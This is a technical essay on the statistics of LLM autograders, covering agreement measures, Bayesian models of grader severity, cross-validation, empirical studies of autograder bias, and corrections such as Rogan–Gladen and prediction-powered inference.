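For scores on an evenly spaced scale, D_o is the average squared difference between two graders' scores for the same response. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table, whichever responses they belong to. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A negative α means that scores for the same response differ more than scores picked at random from the table.

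Allowing for chance can make agreement look much weaker. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Because one category is much more common than the other, chance alone would produce about 56% agreement, so α is only 0.095.

Krippendorff's α also depends on how the difference between two ratings is measured. For one set of ratings, Krippendorff gets an α of 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ordered, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced. Published values are therefore comparable only if they use the same version of α.

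A constant difference in severity can make α negative even when graders rank every response in the same order. Suppose one grader gives three responses a 4, a 5 and a 6, and another gives them a 7, an 8 and a 9. The squared difference is 9 for every response, so D_o is 9. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six scores is 7, so α is 1 − 9/7, or −0.29. Subtracting 3 from the second grader's scores would raise α to 1.

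*krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) explains why severity has this effect. When α is computed with squared differences, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the responses, in a regression with a term for each response but none for the graders. Any difference in severity between graders therefore counts as error.

### Removing the graders' severity

Dubois and colleagues use simulation to separate severity from other disagreement. In their example with four questions and repeated answers, α was below zero for both the original scores and the tables simulated with the fitted regression.

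Dubois and colleagues then subtracted each grader's main effect from the linear predictor in every posterior draw, simulated new scores, and recalculated α, which rose substantially. The grader–question terms were also close to zero, so they concluded that most of the disagreement came from constant differences in severity. This would help Florence, because a constant shift is easier to correct than erratic grading.

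The conclusion is plausible for these data, but a large rise in α doesn't prove it. Suppose two graders differ by 3 points, the responses' quality has a variance of 2, and each score has random error with a variance of 6. Removing the 3-point shift raises α from −0.02 to 0.25, but D_o falls from 21 to 12, so the shift accounts for 43% of the disagreement and random error for the rest. Reporting the change in D_o as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from severity.

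The interval for α also widened after the subtraction. Dubois and colleagues suggest this happened because variation previously explained by the grader's identity became unexplained. That would have happened if they had refitted the regression without the grader terms, but they only removed those terms from the simulation. This removes the variation from the simulated scores without adding it to the error.

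A more likely cause is the same redundancy as in the self-preference regression. Here the priors alone determine how each grader's severity is split between the main effect and the average of that grader's question coefficients. Subtracting the main effect therefore removes too much severity in some draws and too little in others, and either error lowers α. With two graders and the published priors, the leftover gap has a standard deviation of 0.67 log-odds even with unlimited scores. Subtracting both the main effect and the average of the question coefficients would remove all of the severity in every draw.

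This method has a second problem when used on real grades. The regression has terms for questions but not for individual responses, so it assumes that two graders' scores for the same response are independent once the model, question and graders are known. If questions, individual responses and random error each contribute a variance of 1, and the graders are equally severe, the true α for responses is 2/3, but scores simulated without a response term would give 1/3. The code in HiBayES's guide also calculates α from only the grader and item columns. If "item" means the question there, as it does in the regression, the code cannot match two graders' scores for the same response.

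Analysts can calculate uncertainty intervals for α without the regression. Dubois and colleagues say that traditional methods typically return a single value, but Hughes's software calculates intervals by resampling the responses. The choice of resampling method matters, because an older one produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 74% of the time. The regression also lets analysts estimate how much graders would agree if they were equally severe.

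The simulation assumes that severity is a constant shift in log-odds and that nothing else about the grader changes with it. But an autograder told to be more generous might also start overlooking mistakes. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents avoiding "costly re-evaluation" as an advantage of such simulations, and they are useful for deciding what to try. However, only new grades can show whether a revised prompt has the predicted effect.

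A higher α also doesn't show that the rating scale works or that the graders are right, since they may share a bias. *VoirDire* (2026) looks for shared biases by making controlled edits to features such as length and formatting, while trying to keep quality the same, and measuring how the scores change. Compared with other ways of combining autograders, this method reduced the average error by up to 26.8% on tasks with continuous scores and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on pass-or-fail and preference tasks.

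### Comparing regressions by their predictions

An analyst who is unsure whether to add a term can test whether it improves predictions. In leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), the analyst removes one score, fits the regression to the rest, and records the probability that the fitted regression gives the removed score. The analyst repeats this for every score and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. A higher total means better predictions. If one regression gives each of 200 scores a probability of 30% and another gives each 33%, the second regression's total is higher by 200 × ln(1.1), or about 19.

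Refitting the regression 200 times is slow, so software usually estimates the result from a single fit. One method reweights the posterior draws to approximate a fit that leaves out one score. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) measures how well the regression predicts the scores it was fitted to, then subtracts a penalty based on how much each score's log-probability varies between posterior draws. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) shows that the two methods agree in very large samples, but reweighting is more reliable when priors are weak or a few scores have a large influence.

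Dubois and colleagues used both measures for all their comparisons. Besides the grader term, adding length to the regression for pairwise choices clearly improved predictions, while the grader–model terms used to detect self-preference improved them only slightly. The paper found no clear gain from the hierarchical regression, but HiBayES's guide says it fits better than the simpler one.

Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, treats a difference of less than 4 as small, and recommends comparing larger differences with their standard error. This is a reasonable rule for choosing between regressions that will be used for prediction, but it can hide a bias worth correcting. Suppose one extra coefficient measures self-preference, and its estimate is 0.5 log-odds with a standard error of 0.2. In a large sample with a weak prior, adding it improves the LOO result by only about

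2.5² / 2 − 1 ≈ 2.1

The 95% interval for self-preference runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so an evaluator would not want to ignore the effect. Vehtari advises that it often makes more sense to fit the larger regression and examine the coefficient. The coefficients in the published self-preference regression are partly redundant, so the analyst should examine the contrast instead.

### What should the analyst leave out?

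Leaving out one score can be too easy a test when other graders have scored the same response. Suppose a regression has a term for each response, and response quality and grading error both have a variance of 1. The typical error in predicting a score for a response that no one has graded is √2, or 1.41 points. If 11 other graders have already scored the response, the error falls to 1.04, because its quality can be estimated closely from their scores. *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models* (2022) describes this kind of test as closer to interpolation than prediction.

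The analyst can instead leave out larger groups of scores, depending on the claim:

| What the analyst leaves out | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| One score | How well the regression fills gaps in this table |
| All scores for a response | How well it predicts these graders' scores for new responses |
| All scores from a grader | How well it predicts a new grader's scores |

Zhang and colleagues' test on left-out human raters belongs in the bottom row. It removes all of one person's labels but keeps everyone else's, so it tests predictions for a new rater on items that other raters have already labelled.

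The choice of what to leave out can greatly change the result. *Cross-validation for hierarchical models* (Vehtari, 2019) uses data on 30 young rats weighed once a week for five weeks. It compares a regression with one growth line for all rats to a regression with a separate line for each rat. When the test leaves out single weights, the regression with separate lines is ahead by 108.8. When the test leaves out whole rats and predicts their weights separately, the lead shrinks to 7.5, because that regression has no information about how an unseen rat differs from the others.

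If the test instead uses the joint probability of all five weights, the lead is 80.9. Individual lines reflect that a rat that is heavy one week will probably be heavy the next. A response term should have a similar advantage when several graders score a new response, because it allows their scores to be high or low together.

Standard software may not make this choice obvious. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, explain that Stan users typically get the version of WAIC that corresponds to leaving out single observations. They show that leaving out whole groups can lead to very different conclusions, and recommend it as the default for psychological tests, where researchers usually want to generalise to new people. An evaluator who wants to know how models will do on new responses has a similar reason to leave out whole responses.

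The quick approximations can also fail when each response has only a few scores, because removing one score may greatly change that response's term. In the rat example, the reweighting method gave warnings, and its result for one regression was too optimistic by 2.6. Vehtari notes that WAIC fails in the same situations and that its failures are harder to detect. Refitting the regression without the affected scores solves the problem.

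Better predictions do not show that a term measures bias, however the analyst runs the test. A length term will improve predictions if graders reward padding, but also if longer responses really are better. The test measures how well a regression predicts the graders' scores, so a regression that reproduces the graders' shared mistakes will do better than one that predicts the scores they should have given.

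## What have such regressions found in real grades?

Dubois and colleagues used only simulated scores. Several other groups have fitted related regressions to real grades, often in the Rasch tradition and without priors. Their results provide much more evidence about how graders differ than about whether adjusting for those differences gives a truer ranking of models.

### How much do graders differ?

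Some of the most detailed measurements of autograder severity concern hate speech. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol started from 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. A Rasch fit to the human ratings gave each comment a hatefulness score and each question a difficulty. Nine autograders then answered the same questions about 70 of the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol held the scores and difficulties fixed and estimated only the autograders' severities and thresholds. This ignores uncertainty in the fixed values, but that hardly matters because each of the 70 comments had more than 200 human annotations. The fit was not Bayesian, since they used the program Facets, which works by maximum likelihood.

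Severity in this study means reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine autograders were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to the median person and Llama 3.3 70B the furthest away, and their severities differed by 1.09 log-odds. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one were about three times GPT-5.4's.

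Across 33 language models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability. More capable autograders flagged less, which on the whole brought them closer to human graders. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.7 even if we treat the models as independent, which they aren't, because many come from the same few companies. A team that upgrades to a more capable autograder may get fewer flags even if the material stays the same.

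Sunkavalli also used maximum likelihood, with bootstrap intervals, in the essay audit. A separate analysis of variance divides up the variation in the 12 autograders' scores:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Autograder's severity | 16.7% |
| Autograder's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated grading of the same essay | 7.8% |
| Essay topic, alone or combined with the autograder | 4.5% |

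Severity accounts for about 42% of the variance that comes from the autograders, compared with about a sixth among the NeurIPS reviewers. A constant correction for each grader therefore removes more of the disagreement here, but still leaves more than half of it.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports a mixed-effects analysis of five autograders on MT-Bench. The standard deviation between autograders was 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on which model they were grading. Leading models often differ by less than 0.5 points, so the choice of autograder can easily decide which one scores higher.

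### Severity that changes with the material

Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of autograder and question. Of these 90 terms, 30 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce at most about nine. Every autograder was more likely to label comments as hate speech than its overall severity predicted. Most were less likely than predicted to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. For example, one comment used profanity while telling an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people labelled it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the autograders.

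They also added terms for the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 were significant. All nine autograders flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally more reluctant to flag comments about gay people. The two counts don't show that the target matters more than the question, because the analysis of targets used up to 5,990 comments instead of 70, and smaller effects become significant in a larger sample. As with any human anchor, the terms measure how autograders differ from people, but can't establish which of them is right.

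Small changes to the prompt also altered severity. Reversing the order of the ten questions made most autograders less likely to flag, though the effect was clear only for the four least capable. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. Asking the questions one at a time made MiniMax M2.5 more likely to flag, by 0.63 log-odds. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the rubric reversed the severity order of about 5% of pairs of autograders in Portuguese and about 22% in English. A severity estimate therefore applies to an autograder with a particular prompt, and it seems safest to give a revised prompt its own grader term.

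Choi and colleagues fitted a fully Bayesian regression separately to the scores from each of seven autograders. Each autograder scored the same responses under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Quality and the thresholds had Normal(0, 1) priors, and the slopes had a lognormal prior.

They set two standards. For consistency, they measured how much estimated quality varied among responses with the same score, and required this measure to vary by no more than 10% between wordings. For reliability, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect differences between responses, with posterior uncertainty making up the rest. No autograder met both standards for every quality it rated. GPT-4o met them for three of the four qualities of news summaries, but no autograder was consistent on any of the image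 tasks. The consistency measure is based on only four wordings and has no credible intervals, so a narrow pass or fail is weak evidence about an autograder's consistency.

Reliability on the image tasks was between 0.80 and 0.96 even though the autograders' scores had almost no correlation with human scores, so high reliability doesn't guarantee agreement with people. All four wordings went to the same autograder, so its consistent mistakes became part of the regression's quality estimates. The comparison with people also can't reveal a uniformly harsh autograder, because each fit has its own zero point.

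### Do people and autograders struggle with the same cases?

A regression with a single error term assumes that grading is about equally noisy everywhere. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tests a similar assumption on 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 fairly small open-weight autograders rated each summary on four qualities. Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch equation separately to the human and machine ratings and compared the point estimates, without computing posteriors.

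The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues limited the graders to the three human experts and the seven largest autograders.

They then calculated how far each summary's ratings were from the fitted regression's predictions, and called this its residual hardness. The correlation between human and autograder hardness was just 0.145. Checking whether the article supported a summary's claims was harder for the autograders, while judging whether the summary was coherent was harder for people. Noise probably explains part of the weak correlation, since each human figure averages only eight ratings. But people and autograders differ enough in which qualities they find hard to judge to suggest giving them separate error terms for each quality.

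Comparing residuals between separate fits is risky, as Sunkavalli found. The audit measured halo, where a grader's overall impression influences every sub-score, by correlating the residuals of different sub-scores. In the planned comparison, which used separate fits, autograders appeared to have at least as much halo as trained raters. When Sunkavalli put both groups' scores for the same essays into one fit, no autograder had more halo than the worse of the two human raters. The human raters' correlations had risen from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although their scores were the same. Cong and colleagues report that their main results held under several other ways of putting the two groups on one scale, which makes a similar reversal less likely.

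### Safety evaluations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) applied Bayesian regression to safety ratings before autograders were common. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, they analysed 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The 252 raters, at least 60 per conversation, gave about 101,000 overall verdicts of safe, unsure or unsafe. The researchers fitted multilevel regressions with the R package brms, treating the verdicts as ordered categories and the raters' demographic characteristics as predictors.

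In one conversation, the user mentioned looking for a "lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Across the dataset, race and gender had strong combined effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted most strongly to the severity of the harm. The estimate for Indigenous raters must depend a good deal on partial pooling, because there were only ten of them.

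These results make it harder to justify treating severity as a nuisance to subtract. A sum-to-zero constraint would define the chatbot's risk by the average rater on the panel. For the lynching conversation, the expected rate of unsafe verdicts would be 53% with a panel drawn equally from the two groups and 36% with an all-White panel. Statistical adjustment cannot determine which panel is the right reference, so the evaluator has to choose whose judgement the risk estimate should represent.

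The way Homan and colleagues combined answers also magnifies small differences between raters. They counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater objected on any of roughly 20 questions. If the answers were independent, a rater who objected on 1% of questions would call 18% of conversations unsafe, and one who objected on 3% would call 46% unsafe. Fitting the regression to the individual answers would avoid this.

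The study covered a single chatbot, so it could not rank models by risk. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures how consistent autograders in safety evaluations are with themselves and with each other. It deliberately uses no reference answers, so it can't determine which autograder is right.

### Did adjustment change which model came first?

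The clearest change of ranking is in the summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed. The AI model with the best raw average was T5, with 11 billion parameters. After the adjustment for raters, two smaller models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the models' relative standing, and note that severe raters had graded one of these two models.

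I find this hard to accept as it stands, because each of the 19 summary methods had its own regression with its own zero point. If harsh raters marked one method and lenient raters another, the comparison would still include the difference in severity, as it does when graders have no work in common. The comparison works if the same raters marked every method in similar proportions, but then the raw averages would have been largely fair too. The paper says that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they graded, but 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten per article, so the overlap must have been less complete.

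Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried a single regression with a term for each method, but could not estimate it. The likely reason is that each method's term is redundant with the quality of its summaries, a problem like the one in the published self-preference regression. Partially pooling the summaries towards their method's average would solve this, so these data are a good candidate for a Bayesian fit. The published analysis reports no priors.

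Their paper also contradicts itself about raters who favour the middle of the scale. It first says that such raters have closely spaced thresholds, then that they have widely spaced ones. The second statement is correct for the Rasch equation. With three scores and thresholds at −2 and 2, a response of average quality gets the middle score 79% of the time, compared with 45% when the thresholds are at −0.5 and 0.5. Rater 10, whom the paper singles out for central scoring, had widely spaced thresholds, so the diagnosis is still correct.

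On MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* found that two of the five autograders ranked a different model first than the full panel did. Qwen tied for first under its own grading but came last under the panel's. This shows that a single autograder is a poor basis for a ranking, though the panel's average isn't necessarily correct.

Sunkavalli ran the most careful test of whether adjusting for severity changes a ranking, though the test ranked autograders by their agreement with people rather than ranking writers. It estimated each autograder's severity on half the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the autograders again. Of the 66 pairs of autograders, 16 changed order. The largest change in agreement was 0.029, while random corrections could produce changes of up to 0.107. Sunkavalli had registered the test in advance and reported a null result. The test could detect only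 large changes, so it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adjust pairwise choices for each grader's discrimination, since constant severity cancels when a grader compares two models. They multiply the gap between the models' Bradley–Terry scores by a factor for the grader and estimate the scores and factors together by maximum likelihood. They report that the resulting rankings agree better with human preferences than rankings that treat all graders alike.

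The warning that ignoring these factors biases leaderboards needs some qualification. If two graders each make half the comparisons, one with a factor of 2 and the other with a factor of 0.5, pooling their choices makes a true gap of 1 between models look like 1.11 and a gap of 2 look like 1.79. The models still rank in the right order, because both graders prefer the better model more than half the time. With random assignment and plenty of comparisons, ignoring the factors therefore wouldn't change the order if the regression were correct. The better rankings probably come from giving noisy graders less weight when data are limited.

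### Checks against a known answer

Xu and colleagues simulated graders with different discrimination, so the true model scores were known. Their method's 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained them less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates. This shows that the method works when the data follow its equation.

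A harder test uses data that break the regression's assumptions. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) studied a fixed AI system that detects cell nuclei. Five readers examined 1,144 locations on slides from five patients, first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. A Bayesian logistic regression with effects for readers, locations and image regions estimated how often a new reader would agree with the AI.

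The estimated difference between the two conditions was −0.08 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −0.33 to 0.08. Agreement with the AI changed in about 20% of the cases that a reader judged under both conditions, but the average difference was near zero because the changes went in each direction almost equally often.

The level of agreement was much less certain than the difference. It ranged from about 41% to 65% depending on what Olayinka assumed about the dependence between the AI and the readers, and on which patients were included. Changing the priors moved it by only about half a percentage point. For these data, the structure of the regression deserved more attention than the choice of priors.

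Olayinka then simulated 800 datasets that violated the assumptions in eight ways. The difference between conditions was usually easier to recover than the level. But when the dependence between the AI and the readers differed between conditions, the 95% intervals from both of the main regressions missed the true difference in every simulated dataset. A grader who favours one model creates the same kind of problem.

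Corrections to real grades are usually checked against other human grades. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each autograder's average offset, then subtracted it from that autograder's scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 to 160 points out of 1000. Before the correction, Amazon's Nova Lite misclassified 57% of essays at a pass mark of 600, almost all of them as fails. The correction reduced this to 26%, but raised the share of essays wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The human scores also contain errors, which may account for some of the remaining disagreement. On the English essays, which had two trained raters, the best autograder beat the human benchmark for accuracy on only one of four sets.

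Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their real data contain no known values for graders' biases. They found a rank correlation of 0.40 between their regression's uncertainty about a comparison and the disagreement among human raters. The regression's uncertainty was calculated using those same raters' labels, so the correlation is weaker support than it seems.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) objects more generally that, position bias aside, researchers cannot use the grades to identify an autograder's bias towards features of the items themselves. Their correction therefore comes from the prior, even when they report it as an estimate.

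The table shows how far each study got towards testing an adjusted ranking:

| Study | Estimation | Effect on a ranking | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | No priors reported | Two models moved to the top | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Maximum likelihood | Closer to human preferences | Human preferences, simulations |
| Sunkavalli | Maximum likelihood | Autograders changed places, within chance | Human scores |
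| *Rating the Raters* | Maximum likelihood | Did not rank models | Human scale |
| Choi and colleagues | Bayesian | Did not rank models | Human scores |
| Homan and colleagues | Bayesian | One chatbot only | Expert verdicts for some conversations |
| Olayinka | Bayesian | One AI system only | Simulations |

Only the first two studies adjusted a ranking of AI models. In one, the winner changed, but nobody could check whether the new winner was better. In the other, the adjusted rankings were closer to human preferences, which can themselves be biased. None of the three Bayesian studies in the table tested an adjusted ranking of models. The closest to such a test is Vossler and colleagues' work on benchmarks with answer keys, where the Bayesian method did not always beat a simple average.

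## When do other ways of correcting a grader work better?

A team that only wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers may not need a regression to model its graders. Several simpler methods use a sample of human labels to correct the overall rate an autograder reports, and some assume less about how the autograder makes mistakes. These methods are most useful when harm is rare, because a constant severity describes an autograder badly in that case.

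### Rare harms

An autograder's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. If a model's true harm rate is θ, the autograder records a rate of

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, this gives:

| True harm rate | Recorded rate | Shift in log-odds |
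|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | +1.96 |
| 1% | 3.9% | +1.38 |
| 20% | 20.4% | +0.02 |
| 50% | 46.5% | −0.14 |

At a true rate of 1%, the autograder correctly flags 0.9% of all responses and wrongly flags another 3.0%. At 20%, it wrongly flags 2.4% and misses 2.0%, so the two kinds of error almost cancel.

A regression with one severity per grader assumes that the last column is constant. An analyst who validated this autograder on a set in which 20% of responses were harmful would find almost no bias, then report a harm rate of about 3.8% for a model whose true rate is 1%.

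The autograder also distorts comparisons between models. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the true gap is 0.70 log-odds, but the gap in the autograder's scores is only 0.12. A severity term cannot correct this, because it cancels out when the same autograder marks both models. A developer who had halved the true rate of harmful answers would see the measured rate fall only from 3.9% to 3.4%.

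### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation above for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. In the example, J is 0.87, and (0.0387 − 0.03)/0.87 recovers the true rate of 1%. Lee and colleagues' two-stage method applies this formula to autograders.

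The method needs human labels for some harmful and some harmless responses. These responses can come from another model and in any proportion, so a team can reuse an old validation set. But the analyst must assume that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new model's responses.

When harm is rare, the estimated harm rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. An analyst who assumes a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.97 gets an estimate of 2.1%, and one who assumes 0.96 gets an estimate below zero. Even with labels for 300 harmless responses, the standard error of the specificity is about one percentage point.

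### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the model's responses, and the analyst subtracts the autograder's average error on that sample:

estimate = autograder's rate on unlabelled responses − (autograder's rate − human rate on labelled responses)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and people label 500 of them. The autograder flags 3.9% of the other 9,500 as harmful. Among the 500, it flags 20 (4.0%) and people judge 6 harmful (1.2%). The corrected estimate of the harmful rate is 3.9% − (4.0% − 1.2%) = 1.1%.

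A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the autograder counts:

estimate = human rate + λ × (autograder's rate on unlabelled responses − its rate on labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the autograder. The analyst chooses the λ that minimises the variance. For this autograder, at a true harm rate of 1%, that λ is about 0.22.

Both versions work no matter how the autograder errs, but people must label a new set of randomly chosen responses from each model tested.

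Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these standard errors for the example, in percentage points:

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| PPI | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| PPI++ | 0.40 | 0.97 |

At 20%, every correction is much more precise than the human labels alone. At 1%, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are worse than ignoring the autograder, and PPI++ is only slightly better. (The figures for 1% are rough, since a sample of 500 would contain only about five harmful responses.)

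The benefit of PPI++ increases with ρ², the squared correlation between human and autograder labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers an autograder below 0.2 not worth using. The autograder in the example has a ρ² of 0.75 when 20% of responses are harmful, but only 0.20 when 1% are. With PPI++, the 500 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 1,700 human labels alone would in the first case, and 620 in the second. A validation report that gave only sensitivity and specificity would not show this difference.

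When harms are rare, it helps to use the autograder's verdicts to choose which responses people label. People could label a random 250 of the flagged responses and a random 250 of the others, and the analyst could weight each label by the number of responses it represents. In the example with 1% harm, this reduces the standard error to about 0.23 points. Chen and colleagues give a general formula that allows the chance that a person labels a response to depend on the autograder's verdict.

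### Misclassification inside a regression

A Bayesian regression can include sensitivity and specificity in place of a constant severity. For model k and autograder j:

logit θ_k = β₀ + a_k

P(j flags a response from k) = sensitivity_j × θ_k + (1 − specificity_j) × (1 − θ_k)

The first line is the usual linear predictor and can include terms for items or topics. The second line describes the autograder with two numbers instead of one. If a person has labelled a response, the regression uses that label directly. Like the regression with a discrimination factor, this model is not strictly a generalised linear model.

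Suppose the autograder flags 387 of 10,000 responses. In a separate validation set, it flagged 9 of 300 harmless responses and 90 of 100 harmful ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the harm rate is 1.0%, with an approximate 95% interval from −1.3% to 3.3%. With uniform priors on the harm rate and the grader's two error rates, the Bayesian interval runs from nearly zero to about 2.7%. It can't include negative rates, but it is still too wide to distinguish a harm rate of 0.2% from one of 2%.

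An analyst can also fit the three rates by maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail labels, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. With a single model and randomly chosen human labels, the three rates can describe any pattern of human and autograder labels, so the equation adds no assumption. The Bayesian version with weak priors should therefore also match PPI++ when there is plenty of data. Using one sensitivity and specificity for several models does add assumptions.

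With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits them using constrained maximum likelihood. The method calculates a 75% credible interval for each error rate from the human-labelled responses, then looks for the best fit inside those intervals. For example, if the autograder caught 8 of 10 harmful responses, its estimated sensitivity must lie between about 60% and 88%.

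The limits reduce variance but introduce some bias. Shen and colleagues show that errors in the assumed false-positive rate matter most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, such an error causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in sensitivity.

On toxic comments and on potentially unsafe chatbot answers, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which lowers the typical error by less than 5%. A version that groups responses by the autograder's confidence and gives each group its own error rates reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The larger gain suggests that letting error rates vary helps more than constraining them.

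A prior could replace these limits without ruling out any value completely, but it should come from earlier evaluations. Shen and colleagues use the same human labels to set the limits and to fit the rates, which they acknowledge their theory doesn't cover. A Bayesian analysis that used the same labels to set its prior and to fit the rates would count them twice and produce intervals that were too narrow.

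### Joint models from educational testing

Educational researchers have combined the same idea with item response models such as Rasch's. Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, start from a standard model of the human scores and add a second part for the automatic scorer's errors. For a right-or-wrong item:

P(automatic score is right) = f + (1 − f − m) × P(human score is right)

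Here f is the scorer's false-positive rate on that item and m is its false-negative rate. If f is 10% and m is 5%, a student who knows nothing is marked correct 10% of the time, and a perfect student 95% of the time.

People need to score only enough answers to estimate the item's difficulty and the two error rates. After that, automatic scores alone are enough to estimate new students' ability. Bengs and colleagues designed the method for adaptive tests, where the next question has to be chosen before anyone could mark the last answer by hand. They report that allowing for scoring errors reduced their effect on estimated ability, both in simulations and on eight reading items from the international PISA tests.

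The same equations work if AI models replace the students. A second version of the method, which lets the error rates depend on ability, could be particularly useful there. A strong model's wrong answers may be more persuasive than a weak model's, so an autograder might accept a larger share of them. Assuming constant error rates would then inflate the regression's estimate of the strong model's capability.

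Bengs and colleagues treat human scores as correct. When they fit the version with varying error rates, they fix each student's ability at a single estimate from those scores. A fully Bayesian fit could estimate everything together and carry the uncertainty through to the final ability estimates.

### How wide are the intervals in practice?

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated sets of 2,000 responses, with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels and autograders that were 60% to 80% accurate. For every correction, the 90% intervals covered the true value about 90% of the time or more often. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals, because J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was only 0.2.

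They also used human votes from Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They kept 10% of the votes as human labels, treated the rest as unlabelled, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits:

| Method | Width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw autograder scores | Not reported | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
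| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals are useless here, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. The best corrections look less impressive when compared with using the human votes alone, an option missing from the comparison. With 41 to 49 human votes, the textbook interval would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The autograders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, seem to have added nothing, which is unsurprising given that their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

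For rubric scores, Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the average human score for each autograder score, for instance by taking a separate average at each level. In their simulations, when the relationship between human and autograder scores was curved, PPI and PPI++ intervals still had the right coverage but were wider than necessary.

### Can a shared correction reverse a comparison?

Fiedler's biology questions, where an autograder could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, show how a correction can make a comparison worse. If two models share one sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the gap between them is the gap in recorded rates divided by J. A small J therefore magnifies any favouritism. With Mistral Large as the autograder, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, were:

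| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw autograder scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |

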